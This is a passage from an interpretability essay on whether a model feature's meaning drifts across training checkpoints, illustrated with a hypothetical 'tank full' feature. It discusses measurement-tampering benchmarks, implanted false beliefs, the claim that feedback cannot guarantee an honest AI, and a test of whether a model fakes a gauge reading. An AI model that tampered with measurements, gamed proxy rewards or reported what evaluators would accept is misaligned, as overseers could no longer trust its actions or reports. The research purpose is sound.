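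To find out which fault is responsible, they fit the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and to the reconstruction error. A high ratio for the error indicates that the penalty has shrunk the feature's direction, while a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates that other features have replaced it. In the crosscoder with the standard penalty, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Many of them had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5.

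The test would be harder to interpret for the "man" feature. It looks for the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a chat model and its base because most of their directions stay aligned, but a feature's direction can change a good deal during pretraining. If the test didn't find the direction from 1 billion tokens in the model at 4 billion, the feature might be gone or might only have changed direction.

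### Reproducible features without a detectable effect

A difference between two models can be real and still not explain why they behave differently. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared the open model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The features that scored as specific to one model in their crosscoders reappeared when they retrained the crosscoders from other random seeds. But removing these features while the model worked on 100 problems had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of matching magnitude.

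Two further controls suggest why. In the first, both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations from the base model, and none of the 12 crosscoders found a feature specific to one side. In the second, both sides received base-model activations from different halves of the data. These crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many "specific" features as the comparison of the two models had, and these features were about as stable across seeds as the ones from that comparison. They could not reflect anything learned in fine-tuning, because both sides used the same model. The selection evidently responds to any systematic difference between the two streams of activations, and retraining the crosscoder does not remove such a difference.

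The null result is weaker evidence than these controls. If each of the 100 answers is scored right or wrong, a standard sign test can detect a difference only if at least six answers change, all in the same direction. It would miss a feature that mattered for 3% of the problems.

Other features specific to one model do appear to matter. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* reports that a small set of features in a version of Qwen2.5-3B tuned by reinforcement learning causally contributes to its ability to call external tools. That study used crosscoders that reserve part of the dictionary for each model. The task may also make a difference, since a tool call has a fixed format that a few features could control, while solving a mathematical problem draws on much that the base model had already learned. Reproducibility still has some value as evidence, since *Unstable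 Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information relevant to a model's predictions. But this finding is about features in general and does not establish that a particular reproducible feature affects a particular task.

### Aligned activations, different features

Similar activations also don't show that a feature's role is unchanged. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling tools. On held-out examples, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and kept fixed. The resulting feature activations were much less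 similar, especially in the late layer. For the copy trained on logical inference, their similarity was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22.

If two activations have the same length and a cosine of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% of that length, which is more than the cosine seems to allow. Even a tiny difference can switch on a feature that was close to its threshold. For example, suppose a feature is active when the second number in an activation exceeds 1. If the activation changes from (10, 0.9) to (10, 1.1), the feature switches on, even though the cosine between the two activations is 0.9998.

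Chopra also looked for the features that turn on or off most easily. The method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, shifts the original model's activations a typical distance along each one, and counts the features that turn on or off. It simulates these changes one direction at a time rather than observing them in the fine-tuned model. It also ranks the directions only against one another, without comparing them to random shifts of the same size, so it does not show that fine-tuning disturbs features more than random noise would.

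Because the autoencoder stayed fixed, every feature had exactly the same direction before and after fine-tuning. But a feature can keep its direction and still become active in different places, which is a problem for inferring shared function from aligned directions in the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison. Chopra also tested only half of a feature's role, measuring what activates the feature but not how the later layers, which fine-tuning also changed, use it.

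### A new role with the same referent

Suppose a researcher rules out all these faults and shows that a matched feature is equally present at two checkpoints but has different effects. On a strict role theory, its meaning has changed. For example, if the "man" feature was fully present throughout, its meaning had changed by the 4-billion-token checkpoint and mostly changed back by the 286-billion-token one, only because the model's reliance on it for choosing verbs fell and then mostly recovered. A role theorist can make this conclusion less extreme by pointing out that agreement is a small part of the role of "man", so on Block's gradient the meaning barely changed. But RelIE measures only that part, and nobody has measured the rest.

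The referent need not have changed. If someone disconnects a smoke detector from a bell and connects it to a sprinkler, the detector has a different effect but still detects smoke. The later checkpoint might start to use the tank feature to predict that the staff will turn away a delivery, or it might rely on the feature less because it has learned a better one. Neither change gives the feature a new referent. On a theory like Kripke's, in which a later use inherits its referent from an earlier one, a change of effects is never enough by itself to change the referent.

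On Millikan's and Shea's theories, a change in a feature's effects matters to what it refers to only if it alters what has to be true for the feature to be useful. Learning to give answers that agree with the dipstick was such a change. But if the feature that predicts the note about the valve also begins to predict a second note that depends on the gauge, it has more effects while its success still depends on the gauge reading. Its effects could change a great deal in this way without changing its referent.

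By contrast, a switch from the reading to the level might barely change the feature's average effects. Suppose the tank feature affects the model's answers equally on all 2,000 entries with a full reading, but at the later checkpoint it loses this effect on the 20 with a stuck gauge. Its average effect then falls by 1%, and the later checkpoint's RelIE share falls from 0.500 to 0.497.

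## When a model learns more, does the meaning change or only the beliefs?

A feature's effects often change because the model has learned something. By the later checkpoint in the tank example, the model has learned that a jammed float can leave the gauge at full. This connects the "tank full" feature to floats, mechanics and dipsticks for the first time. The feature may still mean what it did, and the model may just have learned more about the same thing. Or the feature may now mean something else, which would be hidden drift.

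Most learning doesn't raise the question of whether a feature's meaning has changed. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes an ontic shift, in which an agent comes to believe that a particular thing exists, from an ontological shift, in which it changes its mind about a whole class of things or their basic structure. Reading that the plant has built a ninth tank is an ontic shift. Learning that a tank has a level that can differ from its gauge reading is closer to an ontological shift, and shifts of that kind put the feature's meaning in doubt.

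### Shared concepts and different beliefs

This question is the second challenge that Fodor and Lepore put to Churchland, and the one they say really worried them. Suppose a concept is a position in a semantic space. One person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Only the first person's space has a dimension for closeness to Guadalajara. How many such differences can there be before their concepts of Nebraska are no longer similar? We can't answer this from the geometry, because it defines similarity only between positions in the same space.

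Adding dimensions may change a concept even if its place on the old ones stays the same. Fodor and Lepore imagine someone who classifies rocks by hardness, shade and weight alone. A second person gives rocks the same place on all three dimensions, but also has a dimension for how animate things are, and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. It's hard to believe that the two have the same concept of a rock. A later checkpoint is in the second person's position. Its tank feature could keep its exact place among everything the early checkpoint could represent and still have acquired strange new neighbours.

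Comparing distances instead of positions, as Laakso and Cottrell did, doesn't help. Fodor and Lepore say this method explains how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, but they had asked how minds with different beliefs can have similar thoughts.

Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, points out that the networks in the colour experiments all learned from the same colour samples, though in different encodings, whereas people learn from different experiences. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs may be equally good at telling dogs from other animals. As a simple model of such a pair, Calvo Garzon describes two networks that learn to add numbers between 0 and 0.5. One is trained on five pairs spread evenly over the possible sums, and the other on fourteen pairs, twelve of which have sums between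 0.2 and 0.4. Calvo Garzon expects their hidden layers to be arranged differently, even if both learn the task.

That prediction was not based on an experiment, and later evidence counts against its strongest form. Huh and colleagues found that capable vision models resemble one another even when trained on different data. Calvo Garzon reports Cottrell's reply that the simulations were never meant to address the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people's concepts of a grandmother, which must differ greatly if everything each person knows about grandmothers is part of the concept. It describes this as a deep problem for any theory that derives meaning from functional relations, and does not resolve it.

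### Which beliefs belong to the meaning?

Calvo Garzon discusses two solutions that Fodor and Lepore had considered and rejected. The first is that only some connections define a concept, while the rest just give information about the thing. Philosophers call a sentence analytic if it states a defining connection ("bachelors are unmarried") and synthetic if it gives other information ("bachelors eat more takeaways"). If the link between "full" and the gauge were analytic, the tank feature would mean the gauge's reading, and learning about jammed floats couldn't change that.

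Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had drawn this line without already assuming a notion of sameness of meaning. He also held that we test beliefs against experience together. When a prediction fails, we can keep any single belief by giving up others, though we hold on to some much more firmly than the rest. Suppose the early checkpoint links "the tank is full", "the gauge reads full" and "another delivery will overflow". It then trains on text about a stuck gauge and a delivery that went in without trouble. Two accounts fit the resulting change in its predictions equally well. We can say that the feature meant that the gauge read full, and the model gave up the belief that a full reading means an overflow, or that the feature meant that the tank was full, and the model stopped treating the gauge as reliable.

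The second solution is to build all concepts from sensory ones that everyone shares. Two checkpoints have a great deal in common at the sensory level, because they read the same tokens. But if the feature's meaning is some function of tokens, the feature stands for a pattern in the plant's paperwork, not for the tank or the gauge.

Other replies are less drastic. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* mentions Shea's proposal that clusters of activations carry content, which makes it easier to compare networks whose details differ. An externalist can say that Homer's word for water and ours refer to the same liquid, despite everything chemists have learned since. This is probably right about water, but it helps less with the tank, where the level and the reading both causally affect the feature.

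### What Newton meant by "mass"

Physicists changed their world model on a grand scale in 1905, and philosophers have argued ever since about what happened to their words. In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In special relativity, no single quantity does both jobs. Rest mass, *m*₀, is the same at any speed, while relativistic mass, *m*, grows with speed:

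$$m=\gamma m_0,\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},\qquad p=mv=\gamma m_0 v .$$

Here *v* is the body's speed, *c* the speed of light and *p* the momentum. For the Earth orbiting the Sun, γ exceeds 1 by about five parts in a billion, so Newton had no evidence that could distinguish the two quantities. Fast particles make the difference obvious, since γ is 1.25 at 60% of the speed of light.

Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact of the matter about which quantity Newton was talking about. On his view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Newton's word partially referred to both. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both choices of referent, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false if the choice makes a difference.

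| Newtonian claim | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| The two previous claims together | False | False | False |

The last row is the attractive part. Newton's theory is definitely wrong, even though neither of the two claims is definitely wrong by itself.

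Field's account falls between two simpler ones. Thomas Kuhn held that "mass" means something different in Einstein's theory, so the two theories do not straightforwardly contradict each other. Defenders of causal theories of reference answer that physicists were talking about the same quantity all along and changed only their beliefs about it. Kuhn's view makes it hard to say what Einstein corrected. Causal theorists, in turn, have to explain how Newton could have referred to one quantity rather than the other through contact with ordinary, slow bodies, for which the two are practically equal.

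The table's verdicts assume that the referent of "velocity" stays fixed. But relativity also has a quantity called proper velocity, which is the distance a body covers divided by the time on a clock that travels with it. It equals γ*v*, so momentum is exactly rest mass times proper velocity. If Newton's "velocity" referred to proper velocity, his equation was true of rest mass. Newton had no evidence to separate the two velocities either. We can therefore make "mass" determinate by choosing a suitable referent for "velocity", much as Quine's linguist could always adjust one translation to preserve another.

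Later usage doesn't settle which quantity Newton's "mass" referred to. Physicists have largely dropped relativistic mass in favour of rest mass, and Vargas (2022), *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, examines what this change means for Kuhn's theory. But "mass" now refers to rest mass because physicists decided to use it that way, and their decision is no evidence about Newton. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, would instead ask whether we can specify a term's referent within the range where its theory is accurate. This seems a good way to check that "mass" referred to something real, but it's less clear that it could show which quantity, since both can be specified at low speeds.

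### Air without phlogiston

The phlogiston theory raises a harder problem, because its central term seems to refer to nothing. The theory held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the air. The course slides *Chemical Revolution* describe how Joseph Priestley heated mercury calx, an oxide of mercury, in a closed vessel and collected a gas in which candles flared and mice stayed conscious longer than in ordinary air. He concluded that the gas could take up more phlogiston than ordinary air, so he named it dephlogisticated air.

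Priestley described the gas we call oxygen as air that had lost its phlogiston. But phlogiston does not exist, so nothing fits that description. Should a historian say that Priestley discovered facts about oxygen, or that he wrote about nothing?

Philip Kitcher argues that what a term refers to depends on the occasion of its use. When Priestley reported how the mice did in dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas in the vessel, which was oxygen. When he used the term for whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air, he referred to nothing. A term can therefore get its referent in several ways, and a change of theory can discard some of them and keep others. Critics object that we often can't tell which way applies in a given sentence. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) accepts that some of phlogiston theory's central terms can count as referring,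 and argues that the theory partly captured the real causal structure. But it concludes that successful reference is not the main thing a defender of scientific realism has to establish.

### Four futures for the tank feature

Field's account fits the early checkpoint fairly well. The prediction that staff will shut the inlet valve is true of the reading, and the prediction that another delivery will overflow is true of the level. If the feature supports both predictions, it partially stands for both the reading and the level. It is then right on every entry except the 20 with a stuck gauge, where it is neither right nor wrong.

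After the model learns to separate the reading from the level, the feature may follow the reading, while other features compute the level. Its activity on the 20 entries is then correct. Or it may follow the level, and either stop activating on those entries or stay active while the model treats that activity as a mistake. Field calls this kind of narrowing a refinement. The feature has lost one of its two partial referents, but no referent that it definitely had. Whether to call this a change of meaning or a gain in knowledge seems largely a matter of taste, but which referent the feature kept matters, at least to anyone who has tied an alarm or a goal to it.

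The feature might also split into two in the later checkpoint, one for the reading and one for the level, just as Newton's mass has two successors in relativity, rest mass and relativistic mass. There would be good reason to count either feature as the old one's successor. If a crosscoder kept only one of them in the old slot, the choice would depend on reconstruction error and sparsity, which don't measure whether a feature has kept the old meaning.

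Finally, the feature might stay mixed. The later checkpoint could learn about stuck gauges and still use one feature for both purposes, since this causes errors on only 1% of full readings. People similarly treat the reading on a bathroom scale as their weight, although they know that scales can be wrong.

Kitcher's approach suggests looking at single activations. A report of the gauge causes some of them, and these would stand for the reading. In a richer log, a note about a dripping overflow pipe might cause others, which would stand for the level. The critics' objection has less force here than with Priestley, because researchers can trace what caused an activation. But when one entry mentions both the gauge and the pipe, the network adds their contributions, so the activation may have no single source.

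### Translating a goal into a new world model

The risks are greater when the old concept is part of a goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and which understands temperature as the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. It can no longer use its goal to decide which states of the world to prefer, so it can't plan until it resolves this ontological crisis.

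De Blanc proposes translating the goal. Both world models consist of a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. Write 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. A map φ assigns to every new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the agent values a new state by the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it. A second map, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be a true inverse, goes the other way. The agent chooses the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible, by minimising

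$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)$$

together with the same terms with the roles of the models reversed. *D* adds up the KL divergences between corresponding columns. The first part compares predictions about what actions do, and the second compares predictions about what the agent will observe.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five positions. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found a map between the old and new positions that matches the ends to the ends and divides the new middle position almost evenly between the old corridor's two middle positions. As one would hope, the translated goal gives a value of 1 to the new right-hand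 end and 0 to every other position.

The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see the thing it wants. Suppose an agent wants a full tank but observes only the gauge. Its old model has two states, "full" and "not full", and predicts a full reading in the first and never in the second. Its new model adds a third state, in which the gauge has stuck at full above a half-empty tank. Let *q* be the probability with which φ translates this third state as "full". The observation term then contributes −log *q*, which is 0 when *q* is 1 and infinite when *q* is 0, so the method can't translate the stuck gauge as just "not full". Minimizing the observation term alone would translate it as "full". The agent would then treat a stuck gauge as at least partly what it wanted.

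De Blanc considered defining goals directly in terms of observations, which would avoid crises. He rejected the idea because we care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. In the tank case, his own method partly reintroduces the proxy. He calls the method ad hoc and too demanding for large models, and he offered it to get others working on the problem.

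John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why goals shouldn't be defined in terms of observations. People care about the true values of variables they infer, such as whether another person is happy. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. Neither a photograph of a smiling stranger nor a false belief would satisfy that hope. But inferred variables belong to a world model, and the world may contain nothing that corresponds to them. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, nothing could satisfy or frustrate that desire. Wentworth thinks that other concepts, such as "tree", correspond to real patterns that a very different mind could also find (natural latents are a later attempt to say which concepts do). The tank's level is surely real enough, but the early checkpoint had no separate variable for it, so a goal formed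 then couldn't have been about the level as opposed to the reading.

### A hundred small steps

Perhaps trained networks never have such a crisis. De Blanc's agent swaps one model of the world for another all at once, whereas training changes a network's weights a little at a time. If a network's values use the same features as its predictions, the values should improve along with the concepts, and the network will never have an old goal that its new concepts can't express.

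*Value systematization*, an essay on how an AI's values might become simpler and more general over time, contains the main premises of this argument. It says that a network's value representations will change only slowly by default, because each training step is local, and that its values will be entangled with the concepts in its world model. It doesn't draw the reassuring conclusion, and is mostly about how values could go wrong.

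The gradualist is right that a sudden crisis is unlikely, but many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that each checkpoint's feature agrees with the previous checkpoint's on 99% of the 10,000 log entries. If each step changes a different 100 entries, then after 100 steps the first and last features will disagree on all 10,000.

That is the worst case. If every entry instead has an independent 1% chance of changing at each step, some entries will change and then change back. Let *aₙ* be the expected agreement with the first checkpoint after *n* steps. An entry agrees at the next step if it agreed and stayed, or disagreed and changed, so

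$$a_{n+1}=0.99\,a_n+0.01\,(1-a_n),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a_n=\frac{1+0.98^{\,n}}{2}.$$

After 100 steps, the agreement is about 57%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. A researcher who compared only neighbouring checkpoints would have seen 99% agreement every time. Similarly, the travellers in the slow-switching stories notice no change from one day to the next, even though what their words refer to gradually shifts.

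Even one step that preserves 99% agreement can be too many, because switching from the reading to the level changes only 20 entries, or 0.2%.

Real training differs from a random walk because data keep correcting the model. Suppose a changed entry has a 10% chance of returning to its original classification at each step, instead of 1%. Changes in the two directions then balance when 1% of the unchanged entries equals 10% of the changed ones, which happens when about 9% of entries differ from the first checkpoint. Agreement with that checkpoint therefore settles near 91%. Something like this may happen to the few Pythia features that Stecher and colleagues could follow through most of training.

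Training data can correct a feature only where the difference between right and wrong entries affects the data. If getting stuck gauges right doesn't help predict any of the training text, the feature's entries for stuck gauges, which are the separating cases, will drift as if there were no correction. Training on dipstick measurements would correct those entries towards the level, even if the feature stood for something else before.

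Values may have even less to keep them from drifting. *Value systematization* points out that beliefs have to fit the data, while the corresponding pressure on values is conservatism, a tendency to preserve the agent's existing values and goals. If the agent preserves the values it had one step ago, conservatism slows the drift but doesn't return the agent to its original values. Developers could counter the drift by continuing to reward the behaviour they originally wanted, as long as their rewards distinguish a full tank from a gauge that reads full.

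### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can now change a model's beliefs on purpose and then examine its internals. The most thorough study of this kind, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all treated some falsehood as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One falsehood was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Others ranged from invented news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

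Most of the implanted beliefs affected the models' answers well beyond the subject matter of the documents. The cake model, for example, used 450°F when it wrote software for a smart oven. Most also survived four rounds of argument with a second model that pointed out contradictions. The models held the blatant falsehoods less firmly. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

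To see how the models represented these claims, the researchers trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and then applied it to the implanted ones. For most facts outside the blatant group, the probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. A second, stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false facts and 20 true ones implanted and another 20 left alone. For each fact, the researchers trained a probe to separate true from false on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. These probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but they missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible ones from before. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief. Their probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the generated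 documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary text does.

These results fit Quine's picture better than they fit a sharp line between meaning and belief. The models' beliefs about obscure events changed easily, their beliefs about basic physics persisted, and other beliefs fell in between. The support is modest because the researchers sorted the facts by plausibility. A belief can be very hard to change just because the training text repeats it often, even if it isn't part of any word's meaning.

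The method also calls for caution. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can't assume a fine-tuned model believes what its training documents said, since it may be playing a role or may hold the belief only in some contexts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models with five implanted falsehoods, including the one about cakes, and found that such training leaves traces researchers can read in the activations. If a cake feature looks different after fine-tuning, the change may reflect the model's recent training on 40,000 documents about baking rather than a change in its concept of a cake.

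A truth probe can't by itself distinguish a new belief from a new meaning. If the probe starts to classify "gravity follows an inverse cube law" as true, the model may have acquired a new belief about gravity, or "gravity" may now refer to something else that does follow that law. The model's other answers are more informative. Slocum and colleagues found that implanting this law also changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. That is what we'd expect if the model still used "gravity" for the force that holds planets in their orbits and had acquired a false belief about it. If only the word's referent had changed, we'd have no reason to expect different estimates about planets.

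## Behavioural and causal tests for a hidden change of reference

In a behavioural test, the tester varies the model's input and compares its answers, for example by asking about distant planets to find out what the model means by "gravity". In a causal test, the tester changes the model's activations directly. Either kind can catch a hidden change of reference, as long as the change would affect what the model does. Behavioural tests take less work, and testers can run most of them without looking inside the model.

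### Writing the missing entries

The log has only 20 separating cases, and a random sample will probably miss them, but a tester can write more. Several hundred invented entries could describe a gauge stuck at full on a half-empty tank, and several hundred more a gauge stuck low on a full tank, which never happens in the log. Each entry also needs a dipstick measurement, because otherwise the model has no information about the actual level. The tester then records the "tank full" feature's activation at each checkpoint. If its activation matches the gauge reading at the early checkpoint and the dipstick measurement at the later one, what activates the feature has changed.

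*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four large datasets of such cases. In one, each input is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside. A "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault, and three print statements measure its shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In a fake positive, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone. For example, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has overwritten the other two measurements. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

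Roger and colleagues started with models that predicted the measurements well and tried to turn them into diamond detectors without using the true labels of the untrusted programs. They scored a detector by how often it rated a random real positive above a random fake one, so a detector that followed only the measurements would score about 50%. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but did not reach the maximum. A matched feature could be scored the same way. If a "diamond present" feature scored 50% at one checkpoint and 95% at a later one, it would have gone from tracking the measurements to tracking the diamond.

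A model's answers are harder to interpret than its activations, because a feature other than the one being tested may produce them. If the later checkpoint's output is that the tank is half empty, a feature that tracks the dipstick could be responsible, while the "tank full" feature still tracks the gauge. To tell which feature produced the answer, the tester would have to remove each one in turn and repeat the question.

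### Telling the model that the gauge was broken

A correction test checks whether the model corrects a feature's activation after reading evidence that it was mistaken. The model reads a log entry with a gauge reading of full and no dipstick measurement, and answers what the gauge showed and whether the tank was full. It then reads that the float had jammed that morning, which doesn't change what the gauge showed, and answers both questions again. If the feature's activity falls and the model becomes less likely to say the tank was full, but its answer about the gauge stays the same, the feature behaves like one for the tank's level rather than the gauge reading.

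In the log, 99% of full readings come from a full tank. A jammed gauge is no evidence about the level, so a well-calibrated model that learns the gauge was jammed should lower its probability that the tank is full from 99% to about 20%, which is how often the tank is full in general. (It might go lower, because in the log a stuck gauge always means that the tank was not full.) The tester should also try an irrelevant correction, such as news that the control-room clock was broken. If the model withdraws its answer then too, it is yielding to corrections whether or not they are relevant.

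*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case. A weather-reporting AI learns that the wind meter at its station has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If the AI's reward depends on another station's observations, its best policy is to stop repeating the meter's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements or from how windy it usually is. An AI rewarded only for matching the meter's reading would have no reason to change.

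Their main theorem is that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if the feedback is always correct during training. An AI that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what the evaluator would accept give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right, so the feedback can't favour the honest one. The theorem does not imply that honest models are rare, but it does suggest a third possibility for the correction test, that the revised answer tracks what a tester would accept. Announcing that the float has jammed makes the acceptable answer fairly obvious, so it would be better to mention the jam indirectly, for example through an invoice for a replacement float.

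The early checkpoint hasn't learned what a jammed float does, so an unchanged answer about the tank is not evidence that its feature stands for the reading.

### Letting the model choose

The most direct way to test what a model's goal refers to is to give it a choice that depends on the referent. Suppose a model must keep a tank full, and the gauge is stuck at a low reading while the tank is half-empty. The model can either pump in liquid, which won't move the needle, or, with equal effort, bend the float so that the gauge reads full. The model would favour pumping if its goal were to raise the level, and bending the float if its goal were to raise the reading.

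A model might also choose the pump because people disapprove of tampering. So the tester should include a version that instructs the model to make the gauge read full for a photograph. If the model still chooses the pump, its first choice was poor evidence about the goal. The whole model produces the choice, as it does answers, so to connect the choice to the "tank full" feature, the tester has to change the feature and see whether the choice changes.

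### Rivals that nobody has thought of

These tests all require the tester to have already thought of the rival referent. If the feature stands for something else, such as what the staff are about to do, testing whether it stands for the reading or the level will give a muddled result and no clue to the reason.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) offers a partial remedy. It trains one network with several output heads, which must all fit the labelled data but give different answers on a second, unlabelled set. A person then labels a few informative cases from the second set to choose among the heads. In the plant, a tester could use the original log to train two heads to predict when the feature is active, while pushing them to disagree about logs from other plants. If the heads disagreed mostly on entries with jammed floats, the tester would discover the rival by reading those entries.

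However, the choice of unlabelled data largely determines which rival appears. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested this with a true rule and a misleading one that both fitted the labelled data. One method recovered the true rule only when the two rules conflicted on all the unlabelled data, while a sequential version of the two-headed approach recovered it when they agreed on half. If no gauge in the other plants' logs ever sticks, the logs contain no cases where the two heads could differ on this point.

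### The interchange intervention

Behavioural tests do not show which part of the model produced an answer. An interchange intervention addresses this by changing one feature and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. The tester runs the model on two inputs, called the base and the source. In the base run, the tester replaces the feature's value with its value from the source run, then runs the remaining layers on the result.

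Let *h*(*b*) and *h*(*s*) be the activations of one layer on the base and the source, and let *u* be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The altered activation is

$$h' = h(b)+\big(u^\top h(s)-u^\top h(b)\big)\,u ,$$

and the model's new answer is *F*(*h*′), where *F* stands for the later layers. Suppose that *u* = (0.6, 0.8), *h*(*b*) = (1, 2) and *h*(*s*) = (3, 4). The feature's value is 2.2 on the base and 5.0 on the source, so the intervention adds 2.8*u* and gives *h*′ = (2.68, 4.24). The value of *h*′ along *u* is now 5.0, as on the source, and its value at right angles to *u* is still −0.4, as on the base.

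*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general definition, in which one can replace any set of a model's internal variables with the values they take on other inputs. Early work swapped individual neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search, which first rotates the activation space and then swaps some of the new axes. Training finds the rotation by comparing the network with a simple causal model of the task. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

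For a matched feature, the crosscoder gives a direction at each checkpoint. The tester should compute the feature's value at each checkpoint from that checkpoint's activations alone, as in the formula, because the shared code combines activations from all checkpoints.

### Four kinds of log entry

To apply this to the tank, the tester writes four kinds of entry, one for each combination of gauge reading (full or below full) and actual state (full or not full). Every entry gives both the gauge reading and a dipstick measurement. After each swap, the tester asks the model "What does the display show?" and "Will another delivery overflow the tank?"

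The table's base is an entry where the gauge reads full but the tank is not full. For each of three hypotheses, the table lists the predicted answers about the display and then about the overflow. In the first, the feature follows the reading and affects only answers about the display. In the second, it follows the level and affects only answers about the overflow. In the third, it follows the reading, but the model uses it rather than the dipstick for both kinds of answer.

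| Source of the feature's value | Reading, for the display | Level, for the overflow | Reading, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | Full, no | Full, no | Full, yes |
| Gauge full, tank full | Full, no | Full, yes | Full, yes |
| Gauge below full, tank not full | Below full, no | Full, no | Below full, no |
| Gauge below full, tank full | Below full, no | Full, yes | Below full, no |

In the second row, for instance, the swap leaves a reading feature unchanged, because the gauge reads full in both entries, but a level feature switches on and the model starts to predict an overflow. No single row separates all three hypotheses, so the tester needs at least two. A thorough test would use each kind of entry as both base and source, for 16 pairings. The first two hypotheses disagree in the 12 pairings where the base and the source are of different kinds.

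Swapping a feature's value between two ordinary entries can show which answers the feature affects. Suppose the gauge and the tank are both full in the base, and neither is full in the source. Swapping a reading feature that serves only the display changes the display answer, and swapping a level feature that serves only the overflow changes the overflow answer. The intervention therefore separates the reading from the level inside the model, although the two nearly always match outside it. But it doesn't show whether the reading or the level sets the feature's value, and testing that still requires the unusual entries.

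### Running the test at both checkpoints

Suppose the early checkpoint's answers fit the last column of the table and the later checkpoint's fit the column for the level. The feature's role has then changed on both its input and output sides, although its match and top examples are the same. It is less clear whether its referent has changed. The early checkpoint's feature may stand for the reading, combined with a belief that gauges are reliable, or it may stand for the level and detect it badly. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so the table can't solve this problem, which is Quine's problem about where to locate a change. If the early results had fitted the first column instead, it would be hard to deny that the feature used to stand for the reading and now stands for the level, unless a referent can persist by inheritance alone.

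The comparison must use the same entries at both checkpoints, since Hoang and colleagues found that a feature's effect varies with context. It must also use the same method to obtain the feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared three families of sparse autoencoders across six language models, and found that removing the feature for a token could matter under one family while being locally redundant under another. If a researcher used different kinds of autoencoder for the two checkpoints, the feature's effects might seem to change when only the dictionary had changed.

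A swap that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the value may have been the same in the base and the source, or another feature may have absorbed part of the information. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two such null results on how post-training changes the way a model carries digits in addition. Neither swapping the learned carry subspace nor transferring short stretches of activations between checkpoints supported a simple account specific to one checkpoint. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the carry information is absent. Giving the models different worked solutions did change their answers, so the answers depended on the written reasoning.

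### Stitching two models together

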